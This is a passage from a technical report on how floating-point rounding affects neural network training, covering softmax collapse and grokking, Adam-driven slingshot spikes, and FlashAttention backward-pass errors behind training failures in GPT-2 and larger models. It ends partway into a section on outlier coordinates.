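$$g_\perp=g-\frac{\theta^\top g}{\theta^\top\theta}\,\theta.$$

⊥Grad makes each update perpendicular to the weights, so the update can't simply enlarge them. Networks trained this way generalised without the long delay, and one version reached 100% test accuracy within 400 steps. Because ⊥Grad also changes the optimisation in exact arithmetic, its success shows that growing logits delay generalisation but doesn't show that rounding does.

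The StableMax results have the same limitation. StableMax also performed worse than softmax on a realistic task. After GPT-2 small was trained on Wikipedia text, the correct next token was among its top five predictions 60.5% of the time with softmax in the loss and 51.9% with StableMax. With ⊥Grad, the figure was 59.6%.

### A fix that keeps the function the same

Barron and colleagues' method is a better test of rounding. It computes the loss by passing $S$ to a standard function that calculates $\log(1+S)$ accurately for small inputs, without first adding $S$ to 1. It computes the correct class's gradient as minus the sum of the other classes' gradients. In exact arithmetic this is the ordinary loss, so switching between them is an equivalent choice.

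They trained one-layer transformers on addition modulo 31 with weight decay, varying the loss and the number format of the logits. The margin in the table is $-\log S$, which measures how far the correct logit is above the others combined:

| Loss | Logit format | Test accuracy | Final margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | BF16 | 93.3% ± 7.4 | 5.1 |
| Standard | FP32 | 94.3% ± 5.4 | 13.0 |
| Standard | FP64 | 100.0% ± 0.0 | 17.9 |
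| Fixed | BF16 | 100.0% ± 0.1 | 17.9 |
| Fixed | FP32 | 100.0% ± 0.0 | 17.9 |
| StableMax | FP32 | 97.3% ± 4.7 | 3,200 |
| StableMax | FP64 | 97.4% ± 4.2 | 3,170 |

With the fix, BF16 and FP32 logits worked as well as FP64. StableMax gave almost the same results in both formats, so its remaining shortfall probably comes from the changed function.

The effect can be much larger without weight decay. In two-layer networks trained to compute $a^2+b^2$ modulo 97, the two versions of the loss gave similar results until test accuracy reached 61%. The standard version then crossed the FP32 threshold, the training loss spiked, and test accuracy fell to 23%, while test accuracy with the fix rose to 85%. This is strong evidence that rounding in the loss can change what a network learns.

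Prieto and colleagues had accidentally found a similar effect when they rewrote PyTorch's log-softmax without its official GPU code. Their models kept learning after the loss reached exactly zero and did better on grokking tasks. They attributed this to how PyTorch calculates gradients for code without an explicit backward pass.

### Delay without collapse

Rounding doesn't explain why grokking takes so long. In *What Does the Weight Norm Control in Grokking?*, Truong (2026) trained networks on modular addition while holding the overall size of their weights fixed. With a modulus of 59, raising that size by 15% increased the median time to grok from 3,675 to 12,600 steps. The larger setting took about as long in FP64, and no examples collapsed in either format.

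Truong then divided the logits by a constant before computing the loss, without changing the size of the weights. Restoring the logits to their original scale removed 83% of the extra delay for this modulus and 89% for a modulus of 97. Large logits therefore slow grokking even when the arithmetic is accurate enough.

Collapse seemed to help in one setting, where the weights were held 25% above their baseline size. In FP32, 31% of examples collapsed and the networks grokked after about 25,000 steps, while in FP64 they had not grokked by step 60,000. Truong calls the FP32 transition spurious and excludes it from the main analysis, but it is still a counterexample to the idea that collapse always prevents generalisation.

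### Slingshot spikes and numerical feature inflation

Long training runs without regularisation often show a repeating pattern. The weights of the last layer grow rapidly, the training loss spikes, and the weights then stop growing for a while. *The Slingshot Mechanism* (2022) called this pattern a slingshot and attributed it to adaptive optimisers such as Adam, which adjust the step size separately for each parameter. In the paper's experiments without explicit regularisation, grokking occurred almost only at the start of a slingshot.

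*Grokking or Glitching?* (Liu, Cao and colleagues, 2026) traces the spikes to softmax collapse. Let $h$ be the feature vector that enters the last layer and $W_k$ the weights that turn it into the logit for class $k$. The gradient of the loss with respect to $W_k$ is its gradient with respect to that logit, multiplied by $h$. The logit gradients should sum to zero across classes, so the gradients for all the $W_k$ should too, and gradient descent should never change the average of the class weights, $W_G$.

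Collapse removes the negative gradient of the correct class and leaves the positive ones. If $r$ is the total probability still assigned to wrong classes, the logit gradients now sum to $r$. With $K$ classes and learning rate $\eta$, the average class weight moves by

$$\Delta W_G=-\frac{\eta r}{K}\,\mu_G,$$

where $\mu_G$ is the average feature vector. Once $W_G$ is no longer zero, it affects the features in turn:

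$$\Delta\mu_G=-\eta r\,W_G.$$

Each average pushes the other further in the opposite direction. Solving the two equations together shows that both grow in proportion to

$$\left(1+\frac{\eta r}{\sqrt K}\right)^t$$

after $t$ steps and end up pointing in opposite directions. Liu and colleagues call this numerical feature inflation.

With ordinary gradient descent, this growth would be slow. For $r=5\times10^{-8}$, ten classes and a learning rate of 0.001, the averages would take about 44 billion steps to double. Adam divides each update by the recent size of the gradient plus a small constant $\varepsilon$, usually $10^{-8}$. When gradients almost vanish, its effective learning rate can approach $0.001/10^{-8}=100{,}000$. At that rate, the averages would double in about 440 steps.

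The derivation assumes that training has arranged the classes symmetrically, that $r$ changes slowly, and that the feature vectors can follow their gradients freely. The last assumption fails in a real network, where features come from shared weights and can't move independently. Measurements still agreed with the main predictions. The average feature vector began to grow rapidly once most examples had collapsed, and the two averages became almost exactly opposite.

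### How Adam turns a returning gradient into a spike

Feature inflation adds a large negative number to every logit. If it added the same amount to all the logits of an example, softmax would cancel it. But examples closer to the decision boundary have a larger $r$ and move faster, which spreads out the features within each class. Eventually the correct logit of some example no longer exceeds the others by enough to cause absorption, and that example's gradient returns.

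The returning gradient is tiny in absolute terms, around $10^{-7}$, but Adam has adapted to much smaller ones. Its update is

$$\eta\,\frac{m}{\sqrt v+\varepsilon},$$

where $m$ is a running average of the gradient and $v$ a running average of its square. Liu and colleagues work through a simplified case in which a gradient of $3\times10^{-9}$ jumps to $1.19\times10^{-7}$. With their settings, $m$ becomes $1.46\times10^{-8}$ and $\sqrt v$ becomes $2.7\times10^{-8}$, giving an update of about 0.0004.

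During a real spike, many last-layer parameters did move up or down by about 0.0004, compared with an average of about 0.00001 beforehand. Because so many parameters moved at once, the predictions became nearly random. However, the simplified case explains the size of the spike better than it explains the small updates beforehand. Even a steady gradient of $3\times10^{-9}$ would give updates of 0.00023, so the gradients before the spike were probably smaller for most parameters or changed sign from step to step.

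Barron and colleagues describe the same interaction with Adam but a simpler trigger, in which weight decay or the remaining gradients of the wrong classes can pull a few examples back below the threshold. Feature inflation may therefore be the main trigger in training without regularisation but unnecessary when weight decay already shrinks the logits.

### Removing the spikes

Liu and colleagues changed one part of training at a time:

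| Change | Effect on slingshot spikes |
|---|---|
| Run all of training in FP64 | None occur |
| Convert only the logits and loss to FP64 | None occur |
| Subtract the mean from each example's logit gradients | None occur |
| Raise Adam's $\varepsilon$ from $10^{-8}$ to $10^{-6}$ | Fewer occur |
| Raise Adam's $\varepsilon$ to $10^{-5}$ | None occur |
| Centre the features across the batch just before the last layer | None occur |
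| Normalise each example's features separately at the same point | They start earlier |
| Keep every logit within 100 of the largest | They remain |

The second change shows that the error comes from the loss calculation, not from elsewhere in the network. The third makes the gradients sum to zero again, which stops $W_G$ from drifting. The last rules out underflow as the cause.

Removing the spikes doesn't necessarily restore learning. If the correct class's gradient has rounded to zero, subtracting the mean gives it only $1/K$ of its true size with $K$ classes, or about 3% with 31 classes. When Barron and colleagues subtracted the mean with an $\varepsilon$ of $10^{-12}$ or less, test accuracy fell below 50%, while their own fix kept it at about 99%.

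Slingshots also occurred in image classification. Liu and colleagues trained a plain feed-forward network, two versions of the convolutional network VGG11, and a vision transformer on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs. They trained each network with five random seeds, using FP32, no weight decay, and either very large batches or the whole dataset at once. All 20 runs had spikes.

ResNet18, another convolutional network, showed no exponential growth. Liu and colleagues found that its remaining wrong-class probability $r$ kept falling quickly, and the growth formula produces exponential growth only if $r$ stays roughly constant. If $r$ falls in proportion to $1/t$, for example, growth is only polynomial. The result fits the theory, but they noticed the fall in $r$ after seeing the exception and didn't test the explanation by slowing that fall.

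### Optimisation or arithmetic?

According to Liu and colleagues, the original slingshot study connected the spikes to the edge of stability, a regime in which the loss surface curves too sharply for the learning rate, so each step overshoots. This regime would also occur in exact arithmetic. Nanda and colleagues instead suspected an interaction between adaptive optimisers and gradients of very different sizes. Prieto and colleagues thought slingshots might help models escape full collapse, but left open whether collapse causes slingshots.

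Liu and colleagues argue against the edge of stability partly by proving that the curvature of the usual classification loss tends to zero as a model's predictions approach certainty, provided the network's derivatives stay bounded. The proof covers only the curvature, but stability depends on the curvature and the step size together. The proof is therefore not decisive for Adam, whose effective learning rate rises as the gradients shrink.

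The precision experiments are more convincing. When a narrow network was trained in FP32, it had unstable periods early and late in training. In FP64, the late spikes disappeared but the early instability remained. The late spikes therefore depend on rounding, while the early instability would be expected at the edge of stability.

Barron and colleagues provide further evidence by varying the precision, which moves the threshold. In their experiments, training became unstable at a margin of about 5.5 in BF16 and 16.6 in FP32. FP64 training was stable at Adam's default $\varepsilon$, but failed near 36.7 when they lowered $\varepsilon$ to $10^{-16}$ and let the margin grow that far. The shape of the loss surface alone wouldn't predict failures at these margins.

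The optimiser still matters. Barron and colleagues calculate that, with weight decay, the margin settles near $\log(1/\varepsilon)$. The default $\varepsilon=10^{-8}$ gives 18.4, just above the FP32 threshold, while $10^{-7}$ gives 16.1, just below it. Liu and colleagues replaced Adam with ordinary gradient descent at a learning rate of 100,000 once the loss had reached zero. A spike occurred at about the same time, but training never recovered. Rounding makes the gradient disappear and return, and when it returns, a very large effective step causes a spike.

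### Why test accuracy can rise with a spike

In Liu and colleagues' modular-division experiment, test accuracy rose in jumps, each coinciding with a spike, and reached 100% after 500,000 training steps. They suggest that a spike moves the model away from its current solution to a point from which training can reach better ones. Prieto and colleagues' suggestion is compatible with this, since a spike that ends collapse also restores the missing gradients.

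Barron and colleagues offer another explanation for networks that normalise their features before the last layer and are trained without weight decay. In these networks, larger earlier weights leave the logits unchanged but make each update smaller relative to the weights. A spike enlarges the weights and so acts like an accidental reduction in the learning rate, which can improve generalisation.

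They found that spikes slowed grokking when weight decay was present, and severely damaged networks with neither weight decay nor normalisation. However, accuracy rose with the spikes in Liu and colleagues' main modular-division transformer, which also had neither. The two experiments used different tasks, architectures and values of $\varepsilon$, so it is unclear which difference explains the conflicting results.

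Grokking doesn't require spikes. Many of Nanda and colleagues' one-layer models trained with weight decay grokked without them, and Barron and colleagues' models grokked faster after the fix removed them.

### Collapse in ordinary training

Slingshots are rare in everyday training because weight decay limits the logits and small batches add noise. A spike develops only if nearly all examples collapse at once. When Liu and colleagues trained VGG11 with batches of 256 images, about half the examples had collapsed after a million steps, but the others kept Adam's averages from shrinking, and no spikes occurred. The average feature vector and the logits still grew rapidly.

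They also trained a language model with 110 million parameters on web text for 100,000 steps, without weight decay. Of the roughly 130,000 tokens in each step, about 4,000 had a loss of exactly zero. Many were parts of fixed phrases, such as "org" in "example.org" or "last" in forms that ask for a first and last name. These tokens provided no gradient to raise the correct logit further, but the model already predicted them almost perfectly.

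Computing the loss more precisely increased logit growth, the opposite of its effect in the image models. With most of the model in BF16, the mean logit reached 183 when the loss was in FP32 and 498 when it was in FP64. Liu and colleagues think this is because some tokens are much more common than others, which gives the average class weight a direction of its own. The features and the average weight then grow in the same direction, and the rounding error counteracts that growth.

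This explanation is plausible but less well tested than the one for slingshots, and the comparison appears to rest on one run per precision. The mean logit is also a poor guide to what the model predicts, because adding the same number to every logit leaves softmax unchanged. The mean could still matter indirectly if the program stores logits in BF16, whose numbers are 1 apart near 183 and 2 apart near 498. Barron and colleagues consider the extreme margins in their experiments uncommon in standard large-scale training.

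### Comparing the circuits

No published study appears to have compared the circuits of matched models trained with and without softmax collapse. The experiments above measure accuracy, loss, logits and weight norms. A network that reaches 85% test accuracy with one version of the loss and drops to 23% with the other must have learned different computations in the two cases. But the worse model might contain a damaged version of the same circuit, a half-formed one, or mostly memorised answers.

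Prieto and colleagues examined the output weights of a network that had grokked modular addition with StableMax and no weight decay. The weights were concentrated in a few frequencies, as in Nanda and colleagues' models, which suggests that the circle-based solution doesn't depend on weight decay. However, Prieto and colleagues call the results "very superficial", and they had no softmax network that grokked under the same conditions to compare it with.

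Similar frequencies wouldn't prove that two models use the same algorithm either. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) describes earlier work in which changing the training settings produced a mechanism called Pizza instead of the Clock mechanism that Nanda and colleagues found. Precision might affect which of the two a model learns, but nobody has tested this.

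A direct comparison would take little compute. Researchers could train a small transformer on modular addition, save it just before the first examples collapse, and continue training from there with the standard FP32 loss, Barron and colleagues' fixed loss, and the standard loss in FP64. They could then remove the key frequencies from each model, as Nanda and colleagues did, and check how the remaining components combine the two inputs. If the fixed and FP64 versions learned the same circuit while the standard FP32 version consistently learned another across many seeds, the difference would be a learned artefact of rounding.

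## A training failure traced to rounding in fused attention

Rounding in attention can also make training fail. The best-studied case is the GPT-2 run described at the start of the report, whose exploding loss Qiu and Yao traced to individual additions. Their explanation depends on what FlashAttention stores and what it recomputes.

### How FlashAttention computes its output

The blocks that FlashAttention processes are called tiles, and they fit in the GPU's small, fast on-chip memory. Besides each row's running maximum $m$ and running sum of exponentials $\ell$, the program keeps an unnormalised output $o$. When a new tile arrives with scores $s_j$ and values $v_j$, the program does the following:

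1. It sets $m'$ to the larger of $m$ and the tile's highest score.
2. It gives each key an unnormalised weight $w_j=e^{s_j-m'}$.
3. It changes the sum to $e^{m-m'}\ell+\sum_j w_j$.
4. It changes the output to $e^{m-m'}o+\sum_j w_jv_j$.

The factor $e^{m-m'}$ corrects the earlier results, which the program calculated relative to the old maximum. After the last tile, the program divides $o$ by $\ell$.

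Suppose a query has scores of 1, 3, 4 and 2, the matching values are 1, 2, 3 and 4, and each tile holds two keys:

| Tile | Maximum | Unnormalised weights | Running sum | Running output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First (scores 1, 3) | 3 | 0.135, 1 | 1.135 | 2.135 |
| Second (scores 4, 2) | 4 | 1, 0.135 | 1.553 | 4.327 |

At the second tile, the maximum rises from 3 to 4, so the program multiplies the old sum and output by $e^{-1}=0.368$ before adding the new terms. The final output is $4.327/1.553=2.786$, which matches ordinary softmax attention.

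### What the backward pass reuses

Training also needs gradients, which depend on the attention weights. FlashAttention saves only the output $O$ and one number per row, $L=m+\log\ell$, so the backward pass recomputes the scores and recovers each weight as $A_j=e^{s_j-L}$. In the example, $L=4.440$, so the score of 3 gives a weight of $e^{3-4.440}=0.237$.

The softmax gradient from the section on masking, $A_j(g_j-\sum_k A_kg_k)$, includes a sum over the whole row, which a program working tile by tile never has in memory at once. FlashAttention avoids the problem with an identity. If $dO$ is the gradient for the output, then the gradient for weight $k$ is $g_k=dO\cdot v_k$, and

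$$\delta=\sum_k A_k\,(dO\cdot v_k)=dO\cdot\sum_k A_kv_k=dO\cdot O.$$

For all positions together, this means multiplying $dO$ and $O$ entry by entry and summing each row.

With $dO=1$ in the example, $\delta$ is 2.786 and the four score gradients are −0.057, −0.186, 0.138 and 0.106. They sum to zero, as softmax gradients should. But BF16 cannot represent 2.786 exactly, so it stores 2.78125. If the program computes $\delta$ from that stored output, the score gradients sum to 0.005. This 0.2% error in the output adds a small push in the direction of the attention-weighted average key.

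### Early measurements

Researchers were concerned about these errors before Qiu and Yao's work. In *Is Flash Attention Stable?*, Golden, Hsia and colleagues (2024) wrote their own version of FlashAttention so that they could vary its number format. On random inputs in BF16, its largest error relative to FP64 attention was about ten times that of eager attention. The two methods' outputs differed more on longer sequences and less with larger tiles, which need fewer rescalings.

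They then trained text-to-image models with each method. The weights drifted apart, but no faster than those of two models with different random starting weights. Switching the number format between FP16 and FP32 caused two to five times as much drift. Golden and colleagues presented this as a first step because they had not linked the deviation to any training failure.

Kernel developers still run similar tests. *Programming AMD XDNA NPUs with Open-source Compiler Tools* (2026) compares a BF16 kernel with FP32 attention on random normal inputs and finds the BF16 kernel accurate over the usual range, with larger errors when scores vary widely. Such tests measure the size of the error on inputs that lack the structure training creates, so they can't show whether errors in a trained model consistently point in the same direction.

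### Narrowing down the failure in GPT-2

Users of nanoGPT, a program for training small GPT models, had reported the exploding loss for more than two years. Qiu and Yao reproduced it in a 12-layer GPT-2 with 12 heads per layer and a 1,024-token context. They recorded the batches from a failed run and replayed them in the same order, so differences in the data could not explain later results. They ran the forward pass in BF16 mixed precision and used no weight decay.

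They changed one part of the program at a time, watching the weights for early signs of failure:

| Change | Result |
|---|---|
| Process the whole text as a single tile | Fails |
| Use FlashAttention in layer 2 only | Fails |
| Use standard attention in layer 2 only | Stable |
| Compute $\delta$ from the attention weights instead of $O$ | Stable |
| Recompute $O$ in FP32 during the backward pass | Stable |
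| Compute $O$ in FP32 during the forward pass | Stable |
| Compute $O$ in FP32 for six heads only | Stable |
| Compute only the unnormalised output in FP32 | Stable |

The first result rules out tiling as the cause. The next two trace the failure to layer 2, where the researchers had noticed unusually large weights. The others show that the failure comes from errors in $\delta$, caused by rounding in the output used to compute it.

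The six heads had query matrices with larger spectral norms than the other heads. The spectral norm is the largest factor by which a matrix can stretch a vector. Qiu and Yao measured 6.27 for head 8 and between 4.12 and 5.39 for the other five. The remaining six heads had norms of 2.68 or less.

### Why the errors lean one way

The rounding errors in head 8 didn't cancel because of how the program added up the values, although rounding to the nearest number is supposed to produce errors that do. Subtracting the row maximum gives every position that has the highest score an unnormalised weight of exactly 1. Ties for the highest score are common when a program stores scores in BF16, because nearby scores often round to the same number.

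When a weight is 1, the value enters the sum unchanged, as a BF16 number with only seven fraction bits. Suppose two such values lie between −2 and −4, where BF16 numbers are 1/64 apart. Their sum lies between −4 and −8, where the spacing is 1/32, so it is either a BF16 number or exactly halfway between two. On its own, the tie-breaking rule would round about half of the halfway cases up and half down.

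But the sum also includes many small contributions from other positions. In the feature that Qiu and Yao examined, most values were negative, so these contributions pushed halfway sums slightly further from zero. In their example, the exact sum is −4.70399, just past the midpoint (−4.703125) between the two nearest BF16 numbers, −4.6875 and −4.71875. The program therefore stores −4.71875, an error of −0.0148.

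When the two large values add up to a BF16 number, rounding drops the small contributions, which gives a much smaller, positive error. In this example, the small contributions move the sum 0.0009 past the midpoint, so the two errors would be about −0.0148 and +0.0009. If both cases were equally common, the average would be −0.0069 per rounding.

Weights below 1 don't usually cause this bias, because multiplying by them gives products with many more digits, which fall almost anywhere between two BF16 numbers.

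### How the errors build up in the query weights

The output was therefore slightly too negative in certain features. The gradient $dO$ was also negative there, so multiplying the two made $\delta$ too large. The accumulated error in $\delta$ stayed positive between steps 6,580 and 6,680, just before the failure.

A steady error in $\delta$ does lasting damage only if it keeps changing the weights in the same direction. For the query matrix $W^Q$, the exact gradient minus the computed one is

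$$\frac{1}{\sqrt d}\sum_{t}(\hat\delta_t-\delta_t)\,(AK)_t^{\top}x_t,$$

where $\hat\delta_t$ is the rounded value at position $t$, $(AK)_t$ is the average key weighted by attention, and $x_t$ is the layer's input. Each term is an error multiplied by a rank-one matrix, meaning one whose rows are all multiples of a single vector.

Qiu and Yao found that these matrices looked similar across positions and training steps. If $R$ is their common pattern, the sum is roughly $R$ times the total error in $\delta$. Because that total is positive, the computed gradient is missing a positive multiple of $R$. Gradient descent subtracts the gradient, so each step adds a little too much of $R$ to the query weights. The weights and activations grow until the loss explodes.

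Qiu and Yao suggest that attention sinks make this more likely, because a sink attracts high scores and so receives an unnormalised weight of 1 more often. They found rows in Llama 3.1 8B where the first token tied with another for the highest score, but they don't predict that this model would fail, and they didn't test the link by removing sinks. Sinks usually have short value vectors, and the rounding bias occurs only when the sum includes at least two large values. A tie between a sink and one other token may therefore contribute less to the bias than a tie between two ordinary tokens.

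### A softmax without weights of 1

To test the explanation, Qiu and Yao changed the number that the program subtracts from each row. If $r$ is the row maximum, they subtract

$$m=\begin{cases}\beta r & \text{if } r>0 \text{ and several scores tie for it,}\\ 0 & \text{if } r<0 \text{ and several scores tie for it,}\\ r & \text{otherwise,}\end{cases}$$

with $\beta$ between 2 and 8. The program counts scores within about 0.001 of the maximum as tied. For two scores tied at 4 and $\beta=2$, it subtracts 8, so both get an unnormalised weight of $e^{-4}=0.018$. Because softmax is shift-invariant, the final weights are the same in exact arithmetic.

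Subtracting a slightly larger constant from every row would not work, because BF16 would then round the weights themselves in a consistent direction. Applying the rule to rows without ties could make all the exponentials underflow when the maximum is large.

With the new rule, GPT-2 small trained for 600,000 steps without the explosion, using either AdamW, a version of Adam, or another optimiser, Muon. GPT-2 medium trained stably for 100,000 steps. This is strong evidence for the explanation, since the rule changes only rounding. Qiu and Yao saw consistent results on three kinds of processor. They caution that they studied one failure in GPT-2, and that other architectures, larger models and FP8 need separate tests.

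### Which program fails

A replication, *One QK Channel, Many Sources* (Xie, Xie and colleagues, 2026), narrowed the scope of this result. It started from Qiu and Yao's public code, which reimplements FlashAttention in PyTorch and keeps the running output, maximum and sum in BF16, whereas the official kernels keep them in FP32.

The reimplementation failed in all six runs, after 700 to 1,400 steps. It failed when only the running output was kept in BF16, and also when only the maximum and sum were. With all three in FP32, no run failed, and one was still stable when Xie and colleagues stopped it after 103,400 steps. The official FlashAttention-2 kernel, PyTorch's own fused attention and untiled attention also stayed stable, in two runs each.

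But those last comparisons ended at step 4,900, and the original run didn't fail until around step 7,000. They show that the official kernels avoid the fast failure, but not that they would avoid a later one. The untiled result also seems to contradict Qiu and Yao, whose single-tile version failed. A likely reason is that their version still rounded the unnormalised output to BF16.

Xie and colleagues then tested which property of the error matters. They took the error that BF16 causes in the backward pass and added it to training in altered forms:

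| Error added to the backward pass | Runs that failed |
|---|---|
| Unaltered | 5 of 5 |
| Same size, with the sign of each entry scrambled | 0 of 4 |
| Random noise of the same size | 0 of 2 |
| Half the size, with the original signs | 3 of 3 |
| Only each head's average error | 6 of 6 |

Training also remained stable when each head's error had one sign within a step but the sign changed randomly between steps. The errors are harmful because they keep the same direction from step to step, which agrees with Qiu and Yao's account. This persistence also explains why the average deviations Golden and colleagues measured were a poor guide to the risk.

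Rounding outside the attention calculation can also make training fail. When Xie and colleagues rounded the gradients of feed-forward or value weights to a 4-bit format, the query weights still grew abnormally and all four runs failed. Normalising each head's queries and keys prevented the failure without removing the rounding. An analyst therefore can't assume from abnormal query weights that the error arose in the attention calculation.

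They also removed the part of each update along the three dominant directions of the query and key matrices. This held the spectral norm of the query matrix between 11 and 15. Removing an equal amount of the update in other directions left the norm between 237 and 491. The runaway growth therefore depends on those few directions, as expected from the common pattern $R$.

### A later failure in FlashAttention-3

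The official kernels can fail in a different way. In *Broken Symmetry in BF16 Attention*, Chen, Dong and colleagues (2026) trained a 450-million-parameter model on 50 billion tokens with FlashAttention-3. Training looked normal for the first 25 billion tokens. The gradient then grew about a thousandfold and the loss rose, but no NaN appeared.

The failure originated in layers 5 and 11. At 33.6 billion tokens, Chen and colleagues recomputed only these layers' attention gradients in FP32, keeping the forward pass outputs bit-for-bit identical. The median size of the whole model's gradient fell from 5,354 to 18, which means nearly all of the original gradient was numerical error.

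Most of this error again came from the saved output, but tied scores did not cause it. To use one fewer instruction, the kernel scales a score and subtracts the scaled maximum in a single operation. It rounds the scaled maximum beforehand but doesn't round the scaled score, so the result for the highest score may not be exactly zero. The unnormalised weight for that score then differs slightly from 1, and the kernel rounds it to BF16 when multiplying the values but not when summing the denominator. Subtracting before scaling removes this error, and training with this fix stayed stable to the end.

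The repaired program's query gradient still had a median error of 219% on inputs from the two layers. The second source of error is entirely in the backward pass, where the kernel rounds the score gradients to BF16 before multiplying them by the keys. The rounded gradients may no longer sum to zero.

In one constructed example, the exact score gradients are 1.0029, −1, −0.0029 and 0, which sum to 0. BF16 rounds the first to 1, so the sum becomes −0.0029. If all four keys have 65,536 as their first coordinate, the first coordinate of the query gradient should be 0, because a value shared by every key shifts all the scores equally and leaves the softmax unchanged. With the usual scaling by 1/8, the program instead returns $-0.0029\times65{,}536/8\approx-24$.

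Chen and colleagues' method, GProj, subtracts a small multiple of the attention weights from the rounded score gradients so that they sum to zero again. It reduced the query gradient's error to 0.34%, about the same as FP32 attention, and made each training step 4.7% slower.

They also tested Qiu and Yao's modified softmax, but that run fell behind and stalled, so they stopped it after 13.2 billion tokens. The released code raises the sum of a tile's weights to $10^{-10}$ whenever it is smaller. If the tied maximum is 30, subtracting 60 leaves each tied key with a weight of about $10^{-13}$, so the sum stays below that minimum even if all 512 keys in a tile tie. The modification is equivalent to standard softmax in exact arithmetic, but it introduced a new numerical error in a model with larger scores.

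Keeping the output in FP32 is a simpler remedy for the first source of error, but it does not correct the rounding of the score gradients. According to Chen and colleagues, the developers of Kimi K3 use this remedy during training. *Kimi K3* (2026) describes a model with 2.8 trillion parameters, so the extra memory is evidently acceptable even at that scale.

### FP8 and 4-bit attention

The same saved output also causes problems in smaller formats. In *Backward-State Policy Is Part of the Learning Algorithm*, Xie, Xie and colleagues (2026) trained a 390-million-parameter model with the FP8 attention in NVIDIA's Transformer Engine library. All three runs failed, ending with validation losses more than 5 above those of matching BF16 runs. When they switched the backward pass to a BF16 version and kept the forward pass in FP8, the losses came within 0.006 of those of the BF16 runs.

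Another experiment shows that successful training depends on more than the accuracy of the saved output. It used stochastic rounding, which rounds up or down at random so that the error averages zero. In one version, $\delta$ used the same rounded output that the forward pass had sent to the next layer. In the other, it used a second random rounding of the original unrounded output, which was just as accurate on average. In all three pairs of runs, the first version failed and the second trained normally.

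The difference arises because the loss depends on the first rounding, so the gradient $dO$ can be correlated with that rounding's error, and their product need not average to zero. The error from a fresh random rounding can't be correlated with $dO$ in this way. Qiu and Yao had observed a correlation between $dO$ and the output error in GPT-2, where both were negative in the same features.

Zhang, Noto and colleagues (2026), in *Attn-QAT*, encountered a related problem when training models for 4-bit attention. Gradients exploded when they combined a 4-bit forward pass with FlashAttention's BF16 backward pass. The identity behind $\delta$ holds only if the output comes from the same weights that the softmax gradient uses, but the forward pass had rounded those weights to 4 bits before computing its output. Zhang and colleagues therefore compute a second, high-precision output and use it only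 for $\delta$. They also round the recomputed weights in the backward pass to 4 bits when calculating the gradient for the values.

### Traces in runs that succeed

An exploding loss makes a numerical fault obvious. For circuits, the more important question is whether the same kind of error can change a model whose training appears normal. Chen and colleagues' runs are the best evidence that it can. They used the same random seed and data order and changed only the attention program:

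| Attention program | Final loss | Final gradient norm | Typical score size in layer 11 | Queries in layer 11 with over 99.9% of attention on one token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FlashAttention-3 | 1.866 | 30.7 | 51,057 | 99.4% |
| FlashAttention-3, forward pass repaired | 1.679 | 0.11 | 49,158 | 99.6% |
| FlashAttention-3, average key subtracted first | 1.903 | 233 | 17,272 | 74% |
| GProj | 1.665 | 0.09 | 7 | 0% |
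| FP32 attention | 1.665 | 0.10 | 7 | 0% |

The attention measurements come from checkpoints at 33.6 billion tokens.

The run with the repaired forward pass finished with small gradients and a loss only 0.014 higher than with FP32 attention. Someone watching the training curves would probably have accepted the run. But nearly every query in layer 11 attended to a single token, a pattern missing from the FP32 and GProj models. GProj uses the same repaired forward pass, so the difference came from errors in the backward pass.

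Chen and colleagues measured all the models with FP32 attention, so the pattern must be in the learned weights. They trained each version only once, but ordinary variation between runs is an unlikely explanation, since the pattern appeared with all three programs that computed inaccurate gradients and neither of the two that computed accurate ones. They didn't investigate what the affected heads do, so it is unknown whether the change disabled a circuit, replaced it with another, or affected heads that contributed little.

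Xie and colleagues' work on backward passes provides a second example, outside attention. They trained BF16 models that rounded the output of certain normalisation steps to 6 bits. The models had the same forward pass and differed only in whether the backward pass used the rounded or original values. All the planned comparisons of final loss stayed within a margin of 0.010, but the learned scaling factors in those steps were smaller in every layer, for both random seeds, when their gradients used the rounded values.

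Other BF16 models may not contain such traces. Chen and colleagues' 450-million-parameter model used an unusual way of combining earlier layers, had no weight decay, and didn't normalise its queries and keys. In a standard transformer with 102 million parameters, attention rounding changed the full gradient by less than 0.3% after 500 steps at the normal learning rate, and by at most 0.88% in later checks. Training became unstable at four times that learning rate, but rounding didn't cause the instability, since the gradient at the worst peak was almost the same in FP32 (4,989 against 4,914).

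A small error at each step suggests that training will be stable but doesn't prove it. When Xie and colleagues reduced the persistent error they added to GPT-2, training still failed, but later. With the smallest error, it failed after 10,100 steps. A run that ended before then would have looked successful even though its query weights were already drifting.

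## Tests of whether rounding causes outlier coordinates

Researchers have also suspected that rounding causes outlier coordinates, which are fixed dimensions of the residual stream with much larger values than the rest. Outlier coordinates stand out throughout a text, unlike massive activations, which appear at only a few positions, such as the attention sink. Elhage and colleagues investigated whether rounding was the cause after Tim Dettmers reported values up to 20 times larger than those in any other coordinate.

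### Why no coordinate should be special

Because blocks read from and write to the residual stream through linear maps, its coordinates should in theory be interchangeable. Suppose a block reads the stream $h$ with a matrix $W_{\text{in}}$ and writes its result $z$ back with a matrix $W_{\text{out}}$. Let $R$ be a rotation, which means that $R^\top R$ is the identity matrix. Now replace $h$ with $Rh$, $W_{\text{in}}$ with $W_{\text{in}}R^\top$, and $W_{\text{out}}$ with $RW_{\text{out}}$:

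$$(W_{\text{in}}R^\top)(Rh)=W_{\text{in}}h,\qquad Rh+(RW_{\text{out}})z=R\,(h+W_{\text{out}}z).$$

The block receives the same input as before, and the stream after it is a rotated version of the old one. If every block, the input embedding and the output layer change in the same way, the model computes the same function. Normalisation doesn't interfere if it only divides by the vector's length, because rotation preserves length.

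Nothing obvious in training favors one rotation of the residual stream over another, so a feature should point in an arbitrary direction. In a stream with $d$ coordinates, a feature of length $a$ would then have a magnitude of roughly $a/\sqrt d$ in each coordinate. If large values keep appearing in the same few coordinates, something in the model or its training must treat those coordinates differently.

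Elhage and colleagues credit Neel Nanda and Alex Silverstein with suggesting that finite precision causes outlier coordinates. Suppose a model stores a 1,280-coordinate residual stream in BF16, and the stream contains a large feature of length 1,000. Spread evenly, the feature adds about 28 to each coordinate, and BF16 numbers near 28 are 0.125 apart. A small feature of length 1, also spread evenly, would add only about 0.028 to each coordinate, and rounding would erase it. If the large feature occupied a single coordinate instead, the small one would survive in the other 1,279. A model might therefore learn to keep large and small features in separate coordinates.

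### Measuring outliers with kurtosis

Elhage and colleagues trained a 200-million-parameter model whose residual stream had 1,280 coordinates. They counted any value above 6 in magnitude as an outlier and ran the model on 128 texts of 1,024 tokens. In a typical layer, between 20 and 60 coordinates had at least one outlier, and the number increased from earlier to later layers.

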